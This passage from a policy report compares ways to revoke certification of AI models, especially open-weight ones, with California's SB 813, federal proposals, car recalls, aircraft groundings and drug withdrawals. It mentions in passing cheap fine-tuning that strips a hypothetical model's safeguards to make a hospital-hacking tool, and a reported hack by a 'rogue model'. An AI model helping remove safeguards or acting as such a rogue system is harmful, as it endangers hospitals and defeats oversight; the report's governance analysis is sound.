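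The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 text of a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The bill would have had the state's Attorney General choose private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models and applications, and to decertify any that stopped meeting the organizations' requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

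The defence depended on whether the model was certified "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". A company that hosted its own model could have switched it off on the day of decertification, leaving few new injuries to sue over, while an open-weight developer would have lost the defence with thousands of copies still running. Victims would still have had to prove negligence, but the developer could have done almost nothing to limit the number of claims.

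A developer facing that prospect would have good reason to test its model thoroughly before publishing it, but also to look for a certifier that was unlikely ever to decertify anything. The committee warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

There were other objections to the shield:

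- The committee imagined a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.
- A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that the shield would survive while a certifier was in the middle of decertifying a developer. For an open-weight model, it would cover injuries from existing copies until the process was over.
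- The bill left certifiers to decide how much a model could change before it needed a new certificate. Private companies would have settled whether a fine-tuned copy still counted as certified.

McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a weaker one. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of 1 May, under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the victim could produce evidence to the contrary. Under that version, a developer whose model was decertified would have lost an advantage at trial rather than near-immunity.

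SB 813 then dropped the certificates too. The January 2026 version, summarised in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), proposed a state commission and "independent verification organizations". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill's official summary changed between versions, and the struck-out passages include certification, decertification and the presumption of care.

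By June the bill gave the commission a more ambitious task, writing both minimum standards for complying with state law and higher, "advanced" safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The legislature removed the commission and both sets of standards before the final vote.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Some online summaries are out of date and still describe the commission. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to draw up rules for designating expert auditors. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The law doesn't provide a certificate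 for models or require developers to hire an auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary.

A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter with auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a California-only regime would add to a patchwork of rules.

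SB 813 offers developers very little in return for an audit. The agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model, so there is no official label. Developers don't need an audit to market a model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued for much the same position in 2025, saying courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

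SB 813 lets California end an auditor's designation, but it doesn't say what happens to the auditor's earlier reports and has no procedure for withdrawing them. The EU, by contrast, requires its authorities to review the certificates a failed certifier issued. Suppose an auditor approves an open-weight model's safeguards in 2028 and someone publishes a cheap way to remove them in 2029. If a victim then sues, the developer could still show the audit to the jury, and the victim's lawyer would have to explain why it was out of date.

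### Eligibility for government purchase

The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that a certificate might be worth having even without immunity, because businesses, consumers and government purchasing officers would trust it.

California has not made its AI purchasing depend on a certificate that could be revoked. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted purchasing rules for them. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that the state has since tightened its oversight of AI companies seeking contracts, and that these companies must now address risks such as bias and harmful content.

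If a state did require one, revocation would work reasonably well against a vendor selling a service built on an open-weight model, because the vendor would have to switch models to get its contract renewed. But an agency can also download the weights for free and run them itself. A purchasing rule would not apply then, because the agency would have bought nothing. The rule would need to cover what agencies use as well as what they buy.

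### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires approval for an AI model, but several proposals would give the government some power over releases. In an essay that the California Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the release of an unsafe frontier model should be "blocked or reversed". Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. A government can block the release of open weights but can't reverse it, so it matters which of these powers a bill contains.

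The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mainly on audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would assess whether the developer was following the law and managing catastrophic risks adequately. If new information or an unexpected ability cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding, the auditor might have to file a supplemental report.

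Supplemental reports are the closest the draft comes to decertification. They would suit open-weight models fairly well in one respect, because the official opinion of a model could change as new attacks appear, even though its weights have not. But a supplemental report would not require anyone to delete a copy of the model. The government could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking the law, and it could revoke an auditor's licence. The draft also does not cover developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less, which would include a small laboratory that releases a powerful model for free.

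A bill under negotiation in the Senate would give the government the more direct power to block the release of certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would also require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let them challenge a decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

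A power to block releases would work as well for open weights as for hosted models, provided that the government used it in time. But the bill might not cover open-weight models. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Open-weight models trail the leaders, so if the test is whether a model is among the most advanced at the time, an open-weight model might never qualify, even if it could do everything that had worried the government in a hosted model a few months earlier. A fixed threshold of dangerous capability would avoid this problem.

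In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that members of the House had proposed a bill authorising the government to shut down or restrict risky models after their release. The bill followed a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. An order against a hosted model would resemble the June shutdown, with clearer authority behind it. Copies of a downloaded model cannot all be shut down from one place, so the government would have to send orders to the companies running them, and it would not know about most of the private copies.

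### Why the White House left out open weights

The federal government already reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order in June 2026. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework tests models' hacking abilities and covers only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so the evidence that it excludes open-weight models comes from leaks.

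Tech Brew offers two likely reasons. One is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a safety review would have little effect. The other is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models, to compete with cheap and increasingly capable Chinese ones.

The first reason is weak. Reviewers can test what a model is able to do once its safeguards are gone, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, even if a review of the safeguards themselves would mean little. An early review is also more useful for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the weights can't be recalled after release. The second reason is a real policy choice. Even a voluntary review takes time and money, and a company giving its model away has less to gain from cooperating. Leaving these models out may well lead to more of them, but it also means that federal officials may not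 examine a powerful open-weight model until after its release.

### One revoked model under each regime

Imagine an open-weight model called Heron. A mid-sized company in Montreal publishes it in January, with a certificate from a private testing body stating that nobody with a modest budget could make it dangerous. By June, four people have copies that matter:

- A software developer in Lyon has built a high-risk medical program on Heron and sold it to hospitals.
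- A contractor in Sacramento runs a Heron-based assistant for a state agency.
- A student in Warsaw has Heron on a laptop.
- An anonymous user has removed its refusals and shared the result over BitTorrent.

Then a researcher shows that $200 of fine-tuning turns Heron into a capable tool for attacking hospital networks. The testing body revokes the certificate.

In the EU, the revocation has no direct legal effect, because the AI Act gives private certificates for general-purpose models no special status. It may still prompt the Commission to evaluate Heron and send the Montreal company an Article 93 request. The company closes its download page and emails the customers it knows. If the high-risk rules are in force by then, the developer in Lyon has to show that its medical program is still safe, and its notified body can revoke the program's certificate if it isn't. Hospitals that use the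 program would then have to stop. The student can carry on, since the Act does not treat private users as deployers. The anonymous user has probably done too little training to count as a provider, and the Commission does not know the user's identity.

Under California's bill of March 2025, the Montreal company's defence would have depended on the date of each injury. Suppose that criminals used the BitTorrent version to shut down one Californian clinic in May and another in July. If the courts accepted that a stripped copy was still the certified model, the company would have had a complete defence against the first clinic but none against the second, although it had no more control over the attackers in May than in July. Under the law that California passed, the two clinics would be in much the same position. The company could show a jury any audit that met the state's standards, and the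 clinics could show the researcher's results. The contractor in Sacramento could keep its contract unless the agency had written a condition about certification into it.

At the federal level, the Great American AI Act might require a supplemental report on Heron, but only if the Montreal company were big enough for the Act to cover it. The Senate negotiators' power to block releases would have helped in January but not by June. An order under the House bill could shut down the contractor's assistant if the final text covered companies that run other people's models, but the BitTorrent copies would stay in circulation. The White House framework would not have caught the problem earlier, because reviewers would never have tested an open-weight model like Heron.

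## Vehicle recalls and aircraft groundings

Nobody could find every copy of Heron, the imaginary model whose certificate a testing body revoked. Car and aircraft regulators face a milder version of this problem, because the product usually belongs to someone else by the time a defect comes to light. US law requires a carmaker to offer a free repair, but most owners don't have to accept it. If an aircraft has a dangerous fault, the US regulator can forbid anyone to fly it until the fault is fixed.

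### How a vehicle recall works

According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, can order a vehicle recall but does not approve vehicles before manufacturers build them. There is therefore no certificate for a recall to revoke.

Suppose the brake hoses on 100,000 hatchbacks turn out to crack with age. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes a process that would run roughly as follows:

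1. The carmaker or NHTSA decides that the hoses are a safety defect.
2. The carmaker files a report with NHTSA that identifies the cars, describes the danger and sets out its plan for a free repair.
3. It looks up the owners. Every car has a unique 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN), and state registration offices hold the name and address that go with it.
4. It posts a letter to each owner within 60 days of filing the report. If the new hoses aren't ready by then, it must write again when they are.
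5. Dealers fit the new hoses free of charge.
6. The carmaker reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

Carmakers start most recalls themselves. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the agency influenced 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, but those 102 covered about half of the 29 million vehicles involved.

NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles fixed by the number recalled, excluding any that the manufacturer reports as scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise unavailable. If dealers fix 60,000 of the 100,000 recalled hatchbacks and the manufacturer reports 10,000 as scrapped, the rate is 60,000 out of 90,000, or 67%. NHTSA cannot independently check the figures it receives.

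### Why many cars never get the repair

Recalls that began in 2024 had an average completion rate of 73.4%, up from 67% the year before. Those averages include lorries and school buses. NHTSA found that owners had obtained the repair for about 61% of the cars and other light vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022, as measured a little over a year into each recall.

These completion rates are high compared with those for other products. In 2023, recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment all had average completion rates below 30%. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to registration, because states keep records of who owns each car and nobody keeps a similar list for child seats.

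Vehicle age affects recall completion rates most. The rate was 84% for recalls in which the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old, and 34% for those in which the oldest was ten or more. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer has the owner's telephone number. Older cars are resold, and their owners tend to use independent garages.

Recall letters often don't reach vehicle owners. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that in older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding repairs might not be receiving its notices. Another project sent people to knock on doors and found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

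Many owners who do get the letter still don't get the car repaired. In a 2018 survey, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason. Some need the car for work, and others suspect that the letter is a sales trick. Delays also reduce completion rates, from roughly 67% when a repair is available within 60 days to 45% when owners have to wait more than a year.

Carmakers get more recalled cars repaired when they work with organisations that owners already deal with. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' notices alone. In Virginia, emails from a toll road operator did eight to ten times better than other methods. But NHTSA has no power to make private owners get their cars fixed.

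### The Takata airbags

The recall of Takata airbags, the largest in US history, shows how much persuasion can achieve. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity. It can then burn too fast and burst its metal container, throwing fragments at the car's occupants. The US recalls cover about 67 million airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers, and NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning* lists 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the country.

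There weren't enough replacement parts at first, so NHTSA sorted the cars into 12 priority groups, broadly starting with the oldest cars in the hottest places. Its deadlines for having parts ready ran from March 2016 to September 2020. It also appointed an independent monitor and pushed carmakers to try mobile repairs, visits to sporting events and door-to-door calls.

Even so, NHTSA says that all 12 manufacturers with cars in the first three groups missed their first repair deadline, at the end of 2017. The extra effort then began to work, and NHTSA reported that the number of unrepaired vehicles in those groups halved during 2018. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) says that by January 2021 about 50 million of the 67 million airbags had been repaired or were "otherwise accounted for".

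"Accounted for" includes cars that were scrapped without being repaired. CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025) cites NHTSA data showing that mechanics had repaired 69% of the airbags by February 2025. A year later, Fiat Chrysler (FCA) still had about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles. It told their owners not to drive them, but this was only a warning.

Interviews with owners help to explain the delay. Many thought that the airbag might simply fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe. They ignored a free repair for something that could kill them, which is a reason to doubt that users will voluntarily delete a withdrawn AI model. Someone using a model to attack hospitals would have even less reason to act than these owners, because they would be giving up a useful tool to protect strangers rather than themselves.

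Australia did much better with the same airbags. NHTSA reports that it reached 99.9% completion after authorities temporarily refused to register unrepaired cars. Australia also set legal deadlines for carmakers, so the result was not due to the registration ban alone. A ban of this kind puts the duty on the person who has the car, and it works because that person must renew the registration every year. Germany can also withdraw the registration of a car whose owner ignores a recall.

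### Selling or renting an unrepaired car

Federal law stops some unrepaired cars from reaching new drivers. Dealers may not sell or lease a new car with an outstanding recall, but they may sell a used one. NHTSA says that people have died in recalled cars bought from used-car dealers. Rental companies must repair a recalled car before renting it out, although the law does not cover the smallest fleets.

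A rental company is easier to regulate than a private owner because it knows where its cars are and has a business to lose. Auction houses also know where their cars are, and in one trial, a manufacturer and an auction house repaired about 90% of the recalled vehicles that passed through. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to companies that sell access to open-weight models, but not to people running private copies.

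### Recalls by software update

Some carmakers can now fix a defect remotely. In 2024, recalls that relied wholly or partly on remote updates covered about 6.8 million vehicles, of which Tesla made about 5.1 million.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles after NHTSA found that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla sent the vehicles software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks, so most owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere.

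The update was quick, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it was good enough, because some cars that had received it had still crashed. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Tesla can repair recalled cars remotely by sending them new software because each car stays connected to the company, though Tesla let drivers undo part of one such repair. A downloaded AI model is also software, but it has no connection to its developer, so it cannot be recalled this way.

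### Aircraft orders that bind the operator

Before a manufacturer can sell a new kind of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly. A plane can lose its permission to fly because of a corroded wing, for example, while the type certificate remains valid.

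When the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive might require airlines to replace a valve within 500 flying hours, or to inspect a part before the next flight. Under Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, anyone who operates an aircraft that doesn't meet the directive breaks the law on every flight.

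The directive therefore binds the current operator, even if the plane has been resold several times without the manufacturer's knowledge or the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. Mechanics record the work in the aircraft's logbooks, and inspectors check those records. In a car recall, by contrast, nearly all the legal duties fall on the manufacturer, and the private owner doesn't have to do anything.

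### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The planes kept flying, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

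China grounded its Boeing 737 MAX fleet on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. On 13 March the FAA prohibited US airlines from flying the MAX and barred everyone else from flying it in US territory. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again. Airlines worldwide had nearly 400 MAX planes.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without revoking or suspending its type certificate, so the design was still legally approved even though nobody could carry passengers in it. Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020 but parked them instead of delivering them.

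The FAA approved a corrected design for the MAX and lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months. A new directive required airlines to install revised software, test the sensors, reroute some wiring and make a test flight with each plane before returning it to service.

The FAA has also acted against a design directly. In June 1979, after a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, it suspended the model's type certificate, the approval of its design, for about five weeks. US airlines had to stop flying the DC-10 during that time because their legal permission to fly it depended on that approval.

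A certificate for an open-weight model is like a type certificate because it approves a design that may have thousands of copies. An issuer could revoke it as easily as the FAA suspended the DC-10's. But individual copies of a model have nothing like an airworthiness certificate. Anyone who has the file can run it without approval, so revoking the model's certificate would not stop people from using their copies.

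### What open weights lack

Vehicle recalls and aircraft groundings depend on four things, which open weights have only in part.

| What the regime needs | Cars | Aircraft | Do open weights have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register of owners | State records, often out of date | National aircraft registers | No. A site can ask people to log in before downloading, but they can pass copies on |
| A unique identity | A VIN for each car | A serial number and registration mark for each plane | Partly. A hash identifies the file but not the individual copy |
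| A remedy | A free repair or a remote update | A corrected design and a required repair | Partly. A developer can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one |
| A visible place of use | Public roads | Airports and controlled airspace | Partly. Commercial services are visible, but private computers are not |

Every exact copy of a file has the same hash, so the hash is more like the name "737 MAX" than one plane's tail number. An inspector who can see the file can use the hash to identify which model someone is running, but not to find out how many other copies exist. A modified copy would not match the revoked entry.

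NHTSA can call a 73.4% completion rate disappointing because it knows how many cars the manufacturer recalled. Nobody could calculate that rate for an open-weight model. If 5,000 companies confirmed that they had deleted their copies, they might be nearly all of the model's users or a small fraction of them.

Time also helps less with AI models, because files don't wear out as cars do. Scrapping old cars has removed many Takata airbags from the roads. Most people will probably move to better models within a year or two, but someone who values an old model because it is dangerous has no reason to switch.

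The row on visible use offers the most hope. A company selling access to a model cannot easily hide from its customers, just as airlines cannot hide their planes from the airports they use. A ban on running a revoked model could therefore be effective against such companies, whatever happened to private copies.

### What "blocked or reversed" could mean

Amodei called for aviation-style regulation of AI just before the government shut down his own company's models. He published his essay on 10 June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived two days later.

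Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that laws requiring AI companies to publish information about their safety practices are no longer enough. He compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to modern economies but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Under his proposal, which is based on the FAA, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

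The choice of the FAA matters, because regulation on the pattern of NHTSA would let companies release models first and recall them later. Testing a design before anyone can use it suits open weights much better. The FAA comparison is harder to apply to Amodei's other verb, "reversed". For a hosted model, the shutdown that June showed what reversal looks like. His essay does not discuss models with published weights, for which the word could have at least three meanings:

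- The developer stops distributing the weights, which leaves existing copies in use.
- The regulator forbids anyone to run the model, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Hospitals and companies selling access would probably comply. Heron's student in Warsaw could ignore the ban with little chance of discovery.
- The regulator punishes the developer, perhaps by banning its next release. This gives other developers a reason to be careful, but the dangerous model stays in use.

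The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay proposes fines and a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects its violations. In extreme cases, the government could require limits on "usage of, and access to, already-deployed models". This part of the framework deals with developers' duties and, unlike a grounding order, does not require other people running a model to stop.

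The proposal includes a version of the FAA's approval of designs, but it doesn't clearly include a version of the FAA's directives to operators. This hardly matters for Anthropic's own products, because the company runs them or can cut off access. For an open-weight model, though, an order that binds operators is the only one of the three meanings of revocation that could stop any existing copy from running.

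The framework's scope is also too narrow. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Heron's mid-sized developer would probably fall below both financial thresholds and so be exempt, however dangerous its model. The FAA, by contrast, requires approval of an airliner whatever the size of its manufacturer. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, which would help if it also replaced the financial tests.

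Open-weight developers might reasonably object that Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain from rules that its open competitors cannot meet. A law requiring every release to be reversible would prevent anyone from publishing weights, but Amodei does not ask for one. A fairer version of his proposal would require stronger evidence before allowing a release that cannot be reversed.

Amodei himself expects the aviation comparison to stop working at some point, perhaps soon. The most powerful systems may then look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons. Governments try to control both who possesses such materials and how people use them. Applying that approach to published weights would make it an offence merely to keep a copy, and enforcing it would mean searching private computers for a file that fits on a portable drive.

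## Drug recalls and withdrawn approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it, much as the FAA approves an aircraft design. But drugs, like cars, then go home with the people who buy them, and no inspector checks which medicines patients still have. If something turns out to be wrong with a drug, it can be recalled or its approval can be withdrawn. People often confuse these two remedies, which are quite different.

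If bits of glass turn up in one batch of a blood-pressure tablet, the company can recall that batch and keep selling the rest, because nothing is wrong with the drug itself. But if the drug damages people's livers, every batch has the same problem, and the FDA can end its approval. US law calls this "withdrawing" approval, but "revoking" is clearer because a company can also decide to withdraw a product from sale.

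The same distinction applies to AI models. A developer that uploads a corrupted file can replace it and ask people to download it again, and the model could keep its certificate. Heron is more like the tablet that damages livers, because anyone could cheaply turn it into a hacking tool.

### How a drug recall works

An FDA manual uses the word "recall" only for products that the agency believes break the law and against which it would otherwise take legal action, such as seizure. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. Each recall also has a depth, or how far along the supply chain the company goes to get the product back. The FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*, a podcast transcript, explains how class and depth usually go together.

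| Class | Danger | Usual depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Patients | Hand sanitiser containing methanol, which is poisonous |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pharmacies and shops | Blood-pressure drugs with too much of an impurity that may cause cancer over many years |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Wholesalers | A minor labelling error |

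Most drug recalls are Class II. The FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* tells patients they can generally keep taking a drug in a Class II or III recall, because stopping the drug is sometimes more dangerous than the defect.

The company proposes the depth of the recall, and the FDA checks it by considering who takes the drug, whether they could notice the fault, and how likely and serious the harm would be. The company then has to follow up with customers who don't respond, and the FDA may contact some of them itself.

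The FDA can order a company to recall food or medical devices, but for most drugs it can only ask. The exception is controlled substances, such as opioids, when the danger is at the Class I level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7980* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would extend the power to order recalls to all drugs. Even a mandatory order is addressed to the company, and patients don't have to return anything.

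A voluntary recall can be slow to reach the people at risk. The health news site MedShadow reports that a medicine from the drug company Glenmark failed to dissolve properly, which could be deadly. It also reports that Glenmark told wholesalers in May 2024 but did not tell the public until June. The daughter of a patient who died alleges in a lawsuit that the notice took weeks longer to reach patients.

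AI certifiers could usefully borrow the idea of recall depth. If an issuer revoked a certificate because of a clerical error, it could ask hosting platforms to correct the model's page and let everyone keep using the model. For a more serious fault, it could also notify companies that run the model for customers. Only the worst cases would call for a warning to everyone with a copy, and the lack of a list of those people would matter most in those cases.

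### How the FDA revokes an approval

US regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, give the FDA several grounds for revoking a drug's approval:

- Evidence shows that the drug is unsafe.
- New evidence means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe.
- There is no longer substantial evidence that the drug works.
- The company's application contained an untrue statement about something important.
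- The company keeps poor records or has not fixed problems in its factory.

Under the second ground, the FDA can withdraw approval when the evidence no longer shows that a drug is safe, even if it hasn't proved that the drug is dangerous. An AI certifier would need a similar rule for cases like the *Deep Ignorance* models, where Rosati and colleagues weakened the evidence of safety without showing that anyone could build a weapon.

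Before revoking an approval, the FDA must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, the US health secretary can suspend the approval first and hold the hearing afterwards. The FDA can also ask the company to give up its right to a hearing and take the drug off the market.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx left the market without regulators revoking its approval. It went on sale in 1999 and, according to PBS (2004), earned the company $2.5 billion in 2003. In a trial that Merck completed in March 2000, heart attacks were five times as common among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking another drug. The warning label did not change until April 2002.

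Merck then ran a three-year trial to see whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Long-term users had twice the heart attack risk of people taking a placebo, and Merck stopped the trial two months early. Healio's *Merck recalls rofecoxib due to increased cardiovascular risk* (2012) reports that the company told the FDA about this on 27 September 2004 and said the next day that it would withdraw the drug. Merck announced a worldwide withdrawal on 30 September, covering 80 countries, and offered to refund patients for unused tablets.

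Merck believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but it withdrew the drug, partly because patients had alternatives. Merck controlled the supply, as Anthropic did when it shut down its hosted models in June 2026, so it could act within days of deciding. Unlike Anthropic, it could not disable the product remotely, and patients still had tablets at home. It could only tell them to see a doctor, and it had to wait for the remaining tablets to run out.

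### Makena and conditional approval

Makena's manufacturer fought to keep the drug on the market, and withdrawing it took years. Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on promising early evidence, as long as it then runs another trial to confirm the benefit.

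*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that Makena reduced births before 37 weeks in the first of two trials, which had 463 women. That trial was not designed to test whether the babies were healthier, which was the purpose of the treatment. Results from the second trial, with 1,708 women in nine countries, came out in 2019, three years late. Among women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Serious problems affected 5.4% of babies in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial did not confirm a benefit.

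The drug stayed on sale for about four more years. The FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) gives the main dates:

- 5 October 2020: the FDA's drug centre proposes revoking the approval.
- 14 October 2020: the manufacturer asks for a hearing.
- 18 August 2021: the FDA agrees to hold one.
- 17–19 October 2022: the hearing takes place.
- 6 April 2023: the FDA revokes the approval with immediate effect.

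Two of those two and a half years passed before the hearing began. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes disputes over documents and a long process of choosing suitable experts. Some of this delay was needed to hear the company's case fairly. Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and that the drug should stay available to those at highest risk while it ran another study. The FDA's scientists looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and did not find one.

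The outside experts voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, and 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale. One of them, Dr Ellenberg, accepted that nobody had proved the drug useless, but said "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". That is a sensible position for an approval system, since a company that asks for approval should have to keep justifying it.

In March 2023, Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let women finish their treatment and to use up its stock. The FDA refused. Perrone (2023), in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention*, reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug it approved on early data off the market. In every earlier case, the company had agreed to withdraw its drug before the FDA forced it to.

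Congress made the withdrawal process faster in December 2022, too late for Makena. The FDA can now also ask companies to start the confirmatory trial before it grants accelerated approval. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven the changes make such delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and lawyer, was more doubtful. He thought the FDA would still be tempted to approve drugs on weak evidence when patients are desperate, but he hoped other companies would now give in sooner.

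In January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare blood vessel diseases, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* reports that the company declined. The FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* alleges that study staff manipulated the main trial to make the drug look effective. The agency has also linked the drug to 76 cases of liver injury, including eight deaths. Amgen (2026) strongly disagrees with the proposal and submitted evidence in July to support its request for a hearing. Tavneos stays on sale in the United States until Amgen removes it or the FDA commissioner orders the company to. Kansteiner's (2026) *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* reports that the European Union had formally reversed its approval by mid-August.

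Delays like these would do more lasting damage with open weights. Each extra month exposed more women to Makena, but the injections stopped once supplies ran out. If 1,000 people a month downloaded a model while its developer contested revocation for 30 months, there would be 30,000 more copies, and revoking certification would remove none of them. Conditional approval therefore suits open weights only if the confirmatory tests are completed before the weights are public.

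### Generic copies and derivatives

On the day the FDA revoked Makena's approval, it also revoked the approvals of eight generic versions held by five companies. It removed all nine products from the Orange Book, its public list of approved drugs, and said it would not accept applications for new copies.

The generics lost their approval because it depended on evidence from the original drug's trials. A generic manufacturer doesn't repeat those trials but shows that its product matches the original, so if the original's evidence fails, the generic no longer has support either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an abbreviated new drug* allows the FDA to revoke the generics' approval along with the original's.

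A manufacturer may also stop selling the original drug by choice, perhaps because it found a danger or just because it was losing money. If generics are on the market, the eCFR's *Determination of reasons for voluntary withdrawal of a listed drug* requires the FDA to determine the reason. If the reason was safety or effectiveness, the eCFR's *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application* gives each generic manufacturer 30 days to respond. The FDA then suspends approval of the generics, except any whose manufacturer has shown that the problem doesn't affect its version, for example because the danger comes from a coating that only the original tablets have.

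This would be a good default for derivatives of a revoked AI model. If a company had a separate certificate for a small, compressed version of Heron, that version would lose its certificate when Heron did, unless the company could show that the $200 attack on Heron doesn't work on the smaller model. The company is better placed than the issuer to run that test and has more reason to pay for it.

But the rule would cover only derivatives whose makers had applied for a certificate. The FDA knew all five companies because each had needed its permission to sell a generic. Most people who modify an open-weight model don't ask anyone's permission, and an issuer may not be able to tell that their model derives from Heron. A generic also has to match the original drug, whereas the person who removed Heron's refusals wanted a model that behaved differently.

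Drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix their own medicines, are a closer parallel to these unregistered derivatives. BioPharma Dive notes that these pharmacies had supplied Makena's active ingredient before 2011, and Covis argued that women would turn to them again. The FDA's scientists replied that this had no bearing on whether Makena deserved approval. The same answer would apply to a developer who argued that revoking a model's certificate would only drive people to worse versions. That might well happen, but a certificate kept in force for this reason would no longer show that the model meets the standard.

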